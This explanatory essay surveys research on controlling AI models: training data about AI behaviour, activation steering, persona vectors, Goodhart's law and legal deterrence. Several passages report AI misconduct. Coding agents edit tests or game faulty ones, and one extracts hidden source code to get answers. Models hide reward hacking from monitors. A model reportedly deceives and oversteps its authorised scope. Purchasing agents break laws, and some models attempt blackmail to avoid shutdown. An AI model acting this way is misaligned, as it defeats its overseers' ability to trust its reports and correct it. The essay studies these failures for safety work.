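
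The test asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations, including some where an AI system would have an incentive to deceive people or resist being switched off. The artificial documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
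| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples worked much better than no examples. Their effect extended to situations the documents had not covered and persisted through the later stages of training. When the researchers then instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time on the first set, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the original training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so a developer could try this on an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

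Some results were counterintuitive. After the later stages of training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The model trained on examples of good behavior became slightly worse during those stages and was no less prone to emergent misalignment than the others. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for some of these patterns.

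The good examples lowered average performance on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do over a long task with real tools. These small models couldn't carry out such tasks. Training each version took about 20,000 hours on a powerful chip, so the researchers trained each only once and could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

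### Searching for a training method

A developer who can't predict which training method will work can try many and keep the best. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this search to AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

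The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five tests of the same failure. For each test *b*, the score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closes:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}},\qquad \text{total}=\left(c_1c_2\cdots c_n\right)^{1/n}.$$

If a method raises a test result from 40% to 70%, it closes half the gap to 100%, so *c<sub>b</sub>* is 0.5. Because the total multiplies these fractions, a method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving on one test and neglecting the rest. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability.

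For all ten failures, the top method improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised only one test, their methods did not generalise. This suggests that several measurements of a disposition constrain it better than one, much as penalising both drag and lift gave better control of a wake than penalising drag alone.

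The agents solved an inverse problem by running the forward problem about 150 times per failure and learning from the results. Neither they nor the researchers needed to know how billions of weights produce sycophancy. This counts against meanderingmoose's view that people need a full model of a system to steer its behaviour, at least when they can measure the behaviour and each trial takes few resources.

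The improvements were partial. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, and the agents' best methods beat the best human idea for each of the seven failures the researchers worked on. But the researchers each had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their proposals, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping to score higher by chance.

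In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only the first part of Anthropic's safety training. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The score covered only the same ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

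All of this depends on knowing which failures to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no test, and that some may appear only in tasks that take days, which makes each trial slow and expensive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also warns that when research is hard to check, AI agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers could then be confident in a model that is unsafe.

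### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model in late September after internal tests. Citing a *Wall Street Journal* article, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking first. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

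Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the same model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope. The two goals may conflict because an agent can treat a missing permission as another obstacle. If so, training that rewards persistence could, as a side effect, make an agent less likely to respect limits, but OpenAI has not shown that this happened.

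The press reports don't include how often the model overstepped or how OpenAI tested it, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was. But they show that a leading developer, with full control over the data, objective and reward, got a disposition it did not want and found out by testing the model. OpenAI could decide against releasing the model before it understood the fault, but it needs to know more to avoid repeating it, and it plans to investigate the cause of the regression.

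## Can one trait of a trained AI model be changed without changing others?

A developer who finds an unwanted trait in a trained model can retrain the model or try to change only that trait. meanderingmoose thought the second option was unavailable, because removing one type of cat from the cat recogniser would require knowing how it represents that type, and in 2020 people seemed far from knowing such things even for simple programs.

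Researchers can now often find how a network represents something without understanding the rest of it. A network's activations are the numbers that its layers pass on while it runs. A language model has thousands of them at each layer, so one can picture its activity at any moment as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts and behaviours seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space. There are exceptions, such as the days of the week, which models represent as a circle, as Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*

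### How activation steering works

To find the direction for a behaviour, researchers collect prompts that bring it out and prompts that don't. They record the activations at one layer for both groups and subtract one average from the other:

$$v=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x),\qquad d=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

*D*<sup>+</sup> and *D*<sup>−</sup> are the two groups of prompts, *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for prompt *x*, and *d* is the difference *v* scaled to a length of 1. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a layer had only three activations and a developer wanted shorter answers.

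| Prompt | Activations |
|---|---|
| Asks for a brief answer, first example | (3, 1, 2) |
| Asks for a brief answer, second example | (5, 1, 0) |
| **Average** | **(4, 1, 1)** |
| Asks for a long answer, first example | (0, 6, 1) |
| Asks for a long answer, second example | (2, 4, 1) |
| **Average** | **(1, 5, 1)** |

The difference between the averages is (3, −4, 0), which has a length of 5, so *d* is (0.6, −0.8, 0). To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of *d* to the activations while the model writes:

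$$h'=h+\alpha d.$$

With a strength *α* of 2, activations of (2, 3, 1) become (3.2, 1.4, 1). A negative *α* would push the model towards longer answers. She can also remove whatever part of the activity lies along the direction, by computing

$$h'=h-d\,(d^{\mathsf T}h).$$

In the example, *d*<sup>T</sup>*h* is −1.2, so (2, 3, 1) becomes (2.72, 2.04, 1), which has no component along *d*. Because this second operation is linear, she can build it into the weights, so the model needs no intervention while it runs.

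A programmer could try the same thing on the cat recogniser. She would record the activations for pictures of Siamese cats and for pictures of other cats, subtract one average from the other, and remove the resulting direction. She would then have to test whether the network ignored only Siamese cats. But she could try this without knowing how the network recognises cats, because she would need only the two sets of pictures and access to the activations. Similarly, the controller of a linear network needed only one measured response curve for one target.

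### Which traits respond?

Some traits respond to steering much better than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, computed steering vectors for 50 behaviours in the model Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 examples for each. They compared steering with telling the same model what to be. Another AI model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100.

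| Type of behaviour | Steering | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but cannot easily supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. The ranking of the other groups is less certain, because stock characters reached higher scores than personality traits in a separate test that varied the vectors' strength. Public figures still came last in that test.

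Strong steering also damages the answers. As Bas and Novak raised the strength, the trait first grew and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent and less relevant. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting. The steering average probably overstates the damage a careful user would see, since it appears to include strengths well beyond the useful range. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) found that moderate steering had a negligible effect on most unrelated tests, and traced the large drops to high strengths.

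An average can also hide opposite effects on different prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a vector had a strong effect on some prompts, almost none on others, and the opposite of the intended effect on still others. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports that steering was weaker than training at making a model rely on the text it was given, but did little harm. The model relied on that text for 46.7% of questions at first, 58.4% with steering and 75.9% after training, so the gain from steering was 40% as large as the gain from training. At one strength, steering improved the result on 10.2% of questions and worsened none.

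The rest of the network can also counteract a steering vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steered models sometimes corrected themselves partway through an answer and tried again. This never happened in 7,892 trials without steering.

### Side effects on 67 behaviours

Making a model more concise can also make it seem less expert. With the three activations above, this could happen if the impression of expertise depends on the second activation, because steering towards brevity reduces that activation from 3 to 1.4.

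Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured the side effects of steering among 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, empathy and the use of analogies. They used three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted for 52, 52 and 47 of the 67 behaviours, respectively. They tried each vector on 96 prompts at five strengths, with four answers at each strength. Another AI model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

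For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a line to see how the score for behaviour *j* changed as they steered harder towards behaviour *i*. If *M<sub>ij</sub>* is the average slope of this line and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the range of strengths that left the text intact, the size of the side effect is

$$\Delta_{ij}=w_i\,M_{ij}.$$

Gemma-3-4B gave some of the strongest examples:

| Steered towards | Also changed | Change in score |
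|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Making code more secure | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Giving minimal answers | Use of examples | −0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for novices | +0.89 |

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, depending on the model. On average, steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007 in a smaller check. Some behaviours were much easier to isolate. On Gemma-3-4B, steering the model's initiative affected 36 other behaviours, but steering its detection of harmful intent affected only nine.

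Similarity between the behaviours' written definitions predicted very little of the pattern of side effects, although some behaviours do overlap in meaning, such as using analogies and keeping explanations simple for novices. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects. The scores are also uncertain. A second AI judge largely agreed with the first, but when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the AI's scores, agreement met the researchers' standard for only four.

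### Forecasting what else will change

Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two behaviours' directions poorly predicts whether steering towards one will strengthen the other. The best version of this comparison explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, partly because the similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, while the side effects often differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

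A map can show how changing one trait might change another. Suppose thoroughness points east, disclosing uncertainty points north, and later layers turn all activity slightly anticlockwise. A push east then ends up pointing slightly north as well, which increases disclosure. A push north ends up pointing slightly west, which reduces thoroughness. Comparing the two original directions would predict no side effect in either case, because they are at right angles.

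The forecasting method of Ong and colleagues takes account of what later layers do:

$$\hat M_{ij}=(Wv_i)\cdot r_j.$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the steering vector for behaviour *i*, and *W* estimates how activity at the steered layer will appear four or five layers later. The vector *r<sub>j</sub>* is the pattern of activity that accompanies behaviour *j* in ordinary answers. The researchers fitted *W* and *r<sub>j</sub>* to about 1,300 to 2,000 answers from the unsteered model. Measuring the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered answers per model.

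For the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, the method correctly forecast whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the researchers could reliably detect in a model's activations. The method was worse at ranking all of a vector's side effects, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.39, where 1 is perfect. A developer could use it to decide which side effects to test for first, but not as a substitute for testing.

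### Wide coupling with few dimensions

The side effects follow a few patterns. One pattern accounts for about 64% of their variance in all three models, and it mainly separates elaborate answers from terse ones. A vector that makes a model take more initiative also tends to make it explain more and give more examples. The side effects have between 4.6 and 4.9 dimensions, by a measure that would equal five if five independent patterns contributed equally. Shuffling the same numbers at random gives 23 to 26 dimensions.

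These results support meanderingmoose's premise that a system's behaviours are interconnected, but count against the conclusion that partial control needs a complete model. If every pair of behaviours interacted in its own way, a developer who changed one would have thousands of separate interactions to learn. Because the side effects share a few patterns, she can summarise much of them by measuring something like how elaborate the answers have become. That measure isn't enough on its own, because removing the main pattern left about half of the significant side effects largely unchanged. Safety-related behaviours also fitted the patterns differently across model families, so results for one model may not apply to another.

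Having few dimensions can also make it harder to move two traits separately. Suppose one unit of steering towards brevity lowers expertise by 0.5, and one unit towards expertise lowers brevity by 0.2. A developer who wants one more unit of brevity and the same expertise can combine *a* units of the first vector with *b* units of the second, where

$$a-0.2\,b=1,\qquad -0.5\,a+b=0.$$

She needs about 1.1 units towards brevity and 0.6 towards expertise, which is a modest correction. But if one unit towards expertise lowered brevity by 1.9, the two vectors would have nearly opposite effects, and she would need 20 units of one and 10 of the other. Steering that strong would probably wreck the text. The same difficulty arose in using the heat pump to warm the bedroom without warming the study.

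Ong and colleagues steered one behaviour at a time, so they didn't test such combinations. They also added each vector at a single layer, and other interventions might independently change traits that changed together in their experiments.

### Different vectors for the same trait

The side effects of a change also depend on how a developer makes it. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods on three models, using 18 sets of test questions. They steered three kinds of behaviour, including bias and hallucination (making things up), and measured the average disturbance to everything else as

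$$\text{entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(y_k^{\text{steered}}-y_k\right)^2},$$

where *y<sub>k</sub>* is the score on test *k* and the sum covers the *n* tests that steering was not meant to affect. If four such tests move by 0, 0, 6 and −8 percentage points, the entanglement is 5 points. Squaring prevents gains on one test from cancelling losses on another.

Reasoning was barely affected, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging a conversation, changed much more, as did moral and political judgements. Entanglement for these behaviours and judgements exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% on the other two models, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed the largest side effects. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right.

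In one comparison, two methods both made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to invent facts, but one also made it less likely to contradict the text it had been given, while the other made it more likely to do so. A developer who wants less hallucination therefore has to specify which kind she means.

Siu and colleagues also tested ways to limit the disturbance. One was to reject any setting that changed the model's response to ordinary prompts too much. Without this filter, steering often affected its target more strongly, but entanglement often more than doubled. Another was conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a prompt resembles the kind it is meant for. This generally caused less entanglement than unfiltered steering while affecting the target about as much. It failed for bias because the prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary ones, so the vector was added when it shouldn't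 have been.

It may be possible to remove some side effects of steering while keeping most of the intended effect. Steering a model towards a harmless trait can weaken its refusal of dangerous requests. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) removed most of this weakening while largely preserving the trait. They chose three behaviours that respond well to steering, so the result may not hold for others.

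### Do changes to a finished model last?

If the developer steers a model by adding a vector while it runs, the effect ends when she stops adding it. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists this reversibility among the strengths of steering, along with precision and low computing requirements, but finds that steering often gives weaker guarantees about the model's behaviour as a whole. For a more lasting change, she can build the steering into the weights, but other people may later train the model further, which can bring the old behaviour back.

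Glass and colleagues tested this by editing the weights of five models to make their answers shorter. They then trained the models on ordinary examples that had not been chosen to undo the edit. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After further training | Share of the change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 100% |
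| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 118% |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 122% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 29% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −3% |

Three models stayed brief, one lost most of the change, and one went back to writing at its original length. When the researchers used reinforcement learning with different data, all five models kept at least 95% of the change. They also edited a safety-related behaviour, which a small part of the training data directly opposed. On average, that change lost 69% of its effect in the first kind of training and 2% in reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues think the outcome depends on how strongly the new training pushes against the edited behaviour.

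Further training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, even where the old behaviour came back, so the models must have produced that behaviour in another way. A developer who checked only that her edit was still in the weights would wrongly conclude that it still worked.

Removing knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning, has the same problem. Further training usually undoes this kind of safeguard much sooner than it undid the effects of O'Brien and colleagues' filtering of the original training text. A model that can recover a behaviour without reversing the edit that suppressed it may be able to recover knowledge in the same way. Testing unlearning therefore requires training the model further as well as asking it about the missing facts.

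Changing a single fact is also difficult because some side effects are desirable. Suppose a museum moves from Paris to Rome and a developer edits a model to reflect this. The model should now also say that the museum is in Italy, but its answers about where other museums are should stay the same. The developer has to test both related facts that should change and ones that shouldn't. Bas and Novak's results for public figures suggest that a steering vector is a poor tool for such edits, since it didn't supply the knowledge needed for a convincing answer.

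### Teaching one trait without another

A developer can also try to separate traits while the model is learning them. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one case, the answers were in French, which the researchers wanted the models to learn, and recommended dangerous sports. Training a model on such recommendations can cause emergent misalignment.

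The method first trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to produce only the unwanted trait. The developer attaches this adapter, freezes it, and trains a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training pushes the second less toward it. The developer then discards the first adapter and keeps the second. Inoculation prompting works similarly but needs a prompt that can bring out the unwanted trait.

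In another experiment, every training answer was in French written in a letter-shifting cipher. Models trained with the adapter learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, so the method separated two skills that always appeared together in the data.

Riché and colleagues compared several methods in nine such experiments. The methods that suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly often preserved less of the wanted one. Concept ablation, which removes the activity linked to an unwanted concept during training, did worse on average than the adapters. The results varied so much between experiments that the researchers are unsure how much better their method is than the best alternatives.

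### Persona vectors during and after training

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. A developer can control a finished model's behaviour by subtracting the vector for an unwanted trait while the model writes. She can also control the model's creation by adding the same vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, a method Chen and colleagues call preventative steering.

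Adding an unwanted trait during training to keep the model from acquiring it works on the same principle as the adapters. Suppose fitting the training data requires a sycophancy level of 10 and the model starts at 2. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 8. If the vector supplies all 8, the weights don't need to change in this respect, and the model returns to 2 when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies only 5, the weights change to supply the other 3, and the model ends up at 5 without the vector.

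Using a vector for the opposite purpose, to strengthen a trait that the training data discourage, is less promising. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the model may then learn to bypass the vector during training, and reports that the vector had less effect on models trained this way.

Using a direction during training can achieve things that adding it to the trained model later cannot. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model with a hidden habit of switching to French. Training that used the direction for this habit led the model to report it clearly on 89% of prompts. Steering, which adds the direction to the running model, worked on 8% at best, and often the model just started speaking French. The researchers designed the training method for this task and included steering only for comparison.

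Chen and a co-author recommended preventative steering because it preserved general ability. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked this on three models, using vectors for sycophancy and hallucination. Without steering, fine-tuning on examples of these traits raised them to 89–100%. The table shows how much of each trait remained when the researchers fine-tuned with the vector added at the highest strength they tried.

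| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

General ability hardly changed as the researchers varied the strength. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 2.1 percentage points for each trait and model. The answers also remained coherent.

Subtracting the vector from a running model brought both traits below 6% on every model. Coherence stayed above 89%, except that it fell to 40% when the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B against hallucination. But they applied this method to the original models, in which the traits were at only 4% to 34%, and they measured MMLU only for the models they had steered during training. The audit therefore can't show which method lowers general ability more for the same reduction in a trait. Each result also comes from a single run.

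The largest side effect was on refusals. When Tang and colleagues added the hallucination vector during training, the share of harmful requests that succeeded in one test fell from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B, and fell steeply on the other two models. Most of this drop came at low vector strengths, where hallucination was still above 96%, so the vector affected refusals more than hallucination, its intended target. This may be partly because fine-tuning on the hallucination examples alone weakened refusals, and adding the vector prevented that. The sycophancy vector changed refusals only slightly, and on every model the three safety tests gave conflicting results on whether the model had become safer.

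## Do incentives, rules and outside limits work where direct control does not?

meanderingmoose concluded that people will have to govern intelligent machines indirectly, by reward and punishment, and offered the legal system as evidence that they know how. Indirect control covers three methods that work in different ways. A reward makes behaviour that scores well more common. A penalty deters an agent that expects it and minds it. A limit removes an option, whatever the agent wants. For a lorry driver, a bonus for each delivery is a reward, a speeding fine is a penalty, and a sharp bend in the road is a limit.

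These methods also require different things of the agent. Reward in training works even on a program that wants nothing. A fine affects only drivers who know about it and would have to pay it themselves, whereas a bend in the road slows all drivers.

### Goodhart's law

People can reward only what they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they want. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

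For example, suppose a developer wants a useful program and scores candidates by the percentage of tests they pass. Among honest candidates, the score equals the program's true quality and is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 99. But one candidate in 1,000 has the expected answers copied into it, so it scores 100 and is useless. If she tries *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, its average quality is

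$$0.999^{\,n}\times\frac{99\,n}{n+1}.$$

The first part is the chance that no candidate is a cheat, and the second is the average score of the best honest candidate.

| Candidates tried | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49 |
| 10 | 90 | 89 |
| 100 | 98 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 |

True quality peaks at about 93 after 31 tries, then falls while the score keeps rising, so the developer can't tell from the score when quality starts to fall. If a reviewer catches nine cheats in ten, average quality after 1,000 tries is 89 instead of 36, but it falls to 36 after 10,000 tries. A better measure lets her make more tries before quality declines, but it still declines eventually.

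### Models that game their tests

Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law in AI training, and it can also make a model misaligned in other ways. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested whether models do something similar after training, when they work as coding agents. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. In one task, the program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and not to edit the test file, but also said that a task would be accepted when all tests passed.

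An agent counted as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote a program that passed the faulty test. Half the attempts included a note that a human auditor would review every change to the files.

| Model | Cheated without the note | Cheated with the note | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 29% |
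| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The auditor seems to have affected only two of the models. This pattern is only suggestive, because Ozer and Nti pooled the first five models they studied in their planned test and found no significant effect after correcting for the number of tests. They added Kimi and Gemini later.

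The agents rarely cheated by accident. In 97% of the cheating attempts, they recognised the conflict in their written reasoning. Asking the models beforehand would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 86% of the coding tasks.

Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority and a note that reporting a conflict was acceptable. All seven models stopped cheating, with no cases in 280 attempts. This suggests that much of the cheating came from instructions that seemed to reward passing the tests above all else. It also counts against meanderingmoose's view that instructions have nothing in a learning system to attach to. But a developer can add such a sentence only for conflicts she has thought of.

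Gaming also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of ten hours means a model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people ten hours. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

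| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It relied on other evidence to judge that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

Punishing visible cheating may only teach a model to hide it. Ozer and Nti cite a 2025 experiment in which models learned to conceal reward hacking from monitors that read their reasoning. METR therefore took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and from OpenAI's decision not to train the model on what its written reasoning looked like. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

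### Does a fine deter an AI agent?

The economist Gary Becker's account of deterrence is that someone breaks a rule when the gain is greater than the expected penalty. If *g* is the gain, *F* is the fine and *p* is the chance of having to pay it, the rule deters them when

$$pF>g.$$

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this on twelve language models. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and was told to watch costs. An environmental law required the company to use certified suppliers for large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the law would save $2,400.

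The strongest penalty was a $7,200 fine with a "likely" audit, and the weakest was a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" one. If "likely" means 80% and "unlikely" means 10%, the expected penalties are $5,760 and $240, so a calculating agent should obey the law under the strongest penalty and break it under the weakest.

A weak penalty can produce less compliance than no penalty. When the prompt stated the law as a firm requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. Adding the weak penalty made no difference to five of them, but compliance fell from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 and from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% under the strong penalty. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of nurseries, where more parents collected their children late after the nurseries introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the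 fine as a price.

Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed the law far more often when the prompt included evidence of enforcement. It obeyed 8% of the time when Okamoto and colleagues stated the law neutrally and described weak enforcement, and 92% of the time when the prompt also said that another company had been fined. These percentages are rough because each comes from at most 25 attempts.

Deadlines, by contrast, reduced compliance. With the same neutral wording and weak enforcement, no model obeyed more than 9% of the time once an employee said the purchase was urgent. Okamoto and colleagues then instructed the models to follow all laws whatever the user asked. Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100% compliance, but none of the others got above 45%.

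The fines in this experiment fell on the company, and the models took account of them because they had instructions to save money. The experiment doesn't show whether an AI agent would change its behaviour to avoid a penalty of its own. Ozer and Nti's results hint that it might not. Threatening to shut the agent down left the rate of cheating almost unchanged, at 67% compared with 68% among the three models that cheated in their original sample, while criticising it for repeated failures raised the rate to 86%. Other researchers, however, have found that models sometimes attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down. Legislators can't assume that a threat that would frighten a person will influence a model, or influence every model in the same way.

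### Should the law punish AI agents?

Some legal scholars think the law will have to penalise AI agents themselves. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare an AI agent to a shop worker who commits murder. If the law could punish only the shop, the worker would have no reason to hold back, and the shop may have had no way of knowing what he was planning. Similarly, people who use AI agents can't check every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. In *Hard AI Crime*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) describe a trading program that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for this, but that the law could still deter the program if it counts penalties as losses.

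The main obstacle, according to Arbel and colleagues, is working out which agent to penalise. In their hypothetical example, an AI assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, the copies consult other companies' systems, and one of these programs breaks into a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist by the time the FBI arrives. If investigators know only that one of the 18 copies, counting the original, did it and penalise one at random, they have a one in 18 chance of picking the culprit. The penalty would then have to be 18 times as large to deter as well as one that always reached the culprit. If all the copies share one goal, deleting one may hardly matter to the rest.

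Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI agents. It would hold money and computing power, and every official act would need its digital certificate. A court could then fine the company without working out which program did what. The agents in charge would have a reason to keep out any program that might waste the company's resources or get it fined. This assumes that AI agents need those resources for their goals and plan far enough ahead to protect them. The arrangement would also give AI agents more power over property, and Arbel and colleagues discuss the objection that this could gradually disempower people.

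Other scholars would rather punish only people. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* accepts that punishing AI could deter harm but concludes that it isn't justified, because it would need radical legal changes and modest changes to the laws for people would work better. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute suggest that developers build a mechanism for obeying the law into each agent, and that courts punish people who leave it out.

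In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) also want agents that refuse to break the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They point out that liability is a weak safeguard there because legal immunity often protects officials and the state. Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that this proposal would give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons.

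*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the appeal of an agent that is internally committed to the law and would obey it even without the threat of a penalty. Many people are like this, which is partly why societies can manage with few police. But a developer can produce such an agent only by shaping its dispositions in training, so law can't fully replace control over how an agent is created. Law supports that control, since penalties for developers give them a reason to train law-abiding agents.

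### Safety as a property of the whole system

A limit doesn't depend on an agent's goals. Ozer and Nti ran the code their agents wrote inside sealed software containers with no network connection, so it couldn't reach the internet unless a container had a flaw. Limits also reduce the number of situations a controller must be ready to respond to, which makes the law of requisite variety easier to satisfy.

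But a limit blocks only the methods it covers. In Ozer and Nti's original sample, three models cheated 264 times but edited the test file in only 27 of those cases. Locking the file would have stopped those edits but not the other 237 cases, in which the agents changed their own programs. Some of the agents that edited the file might have changed their programs instead.

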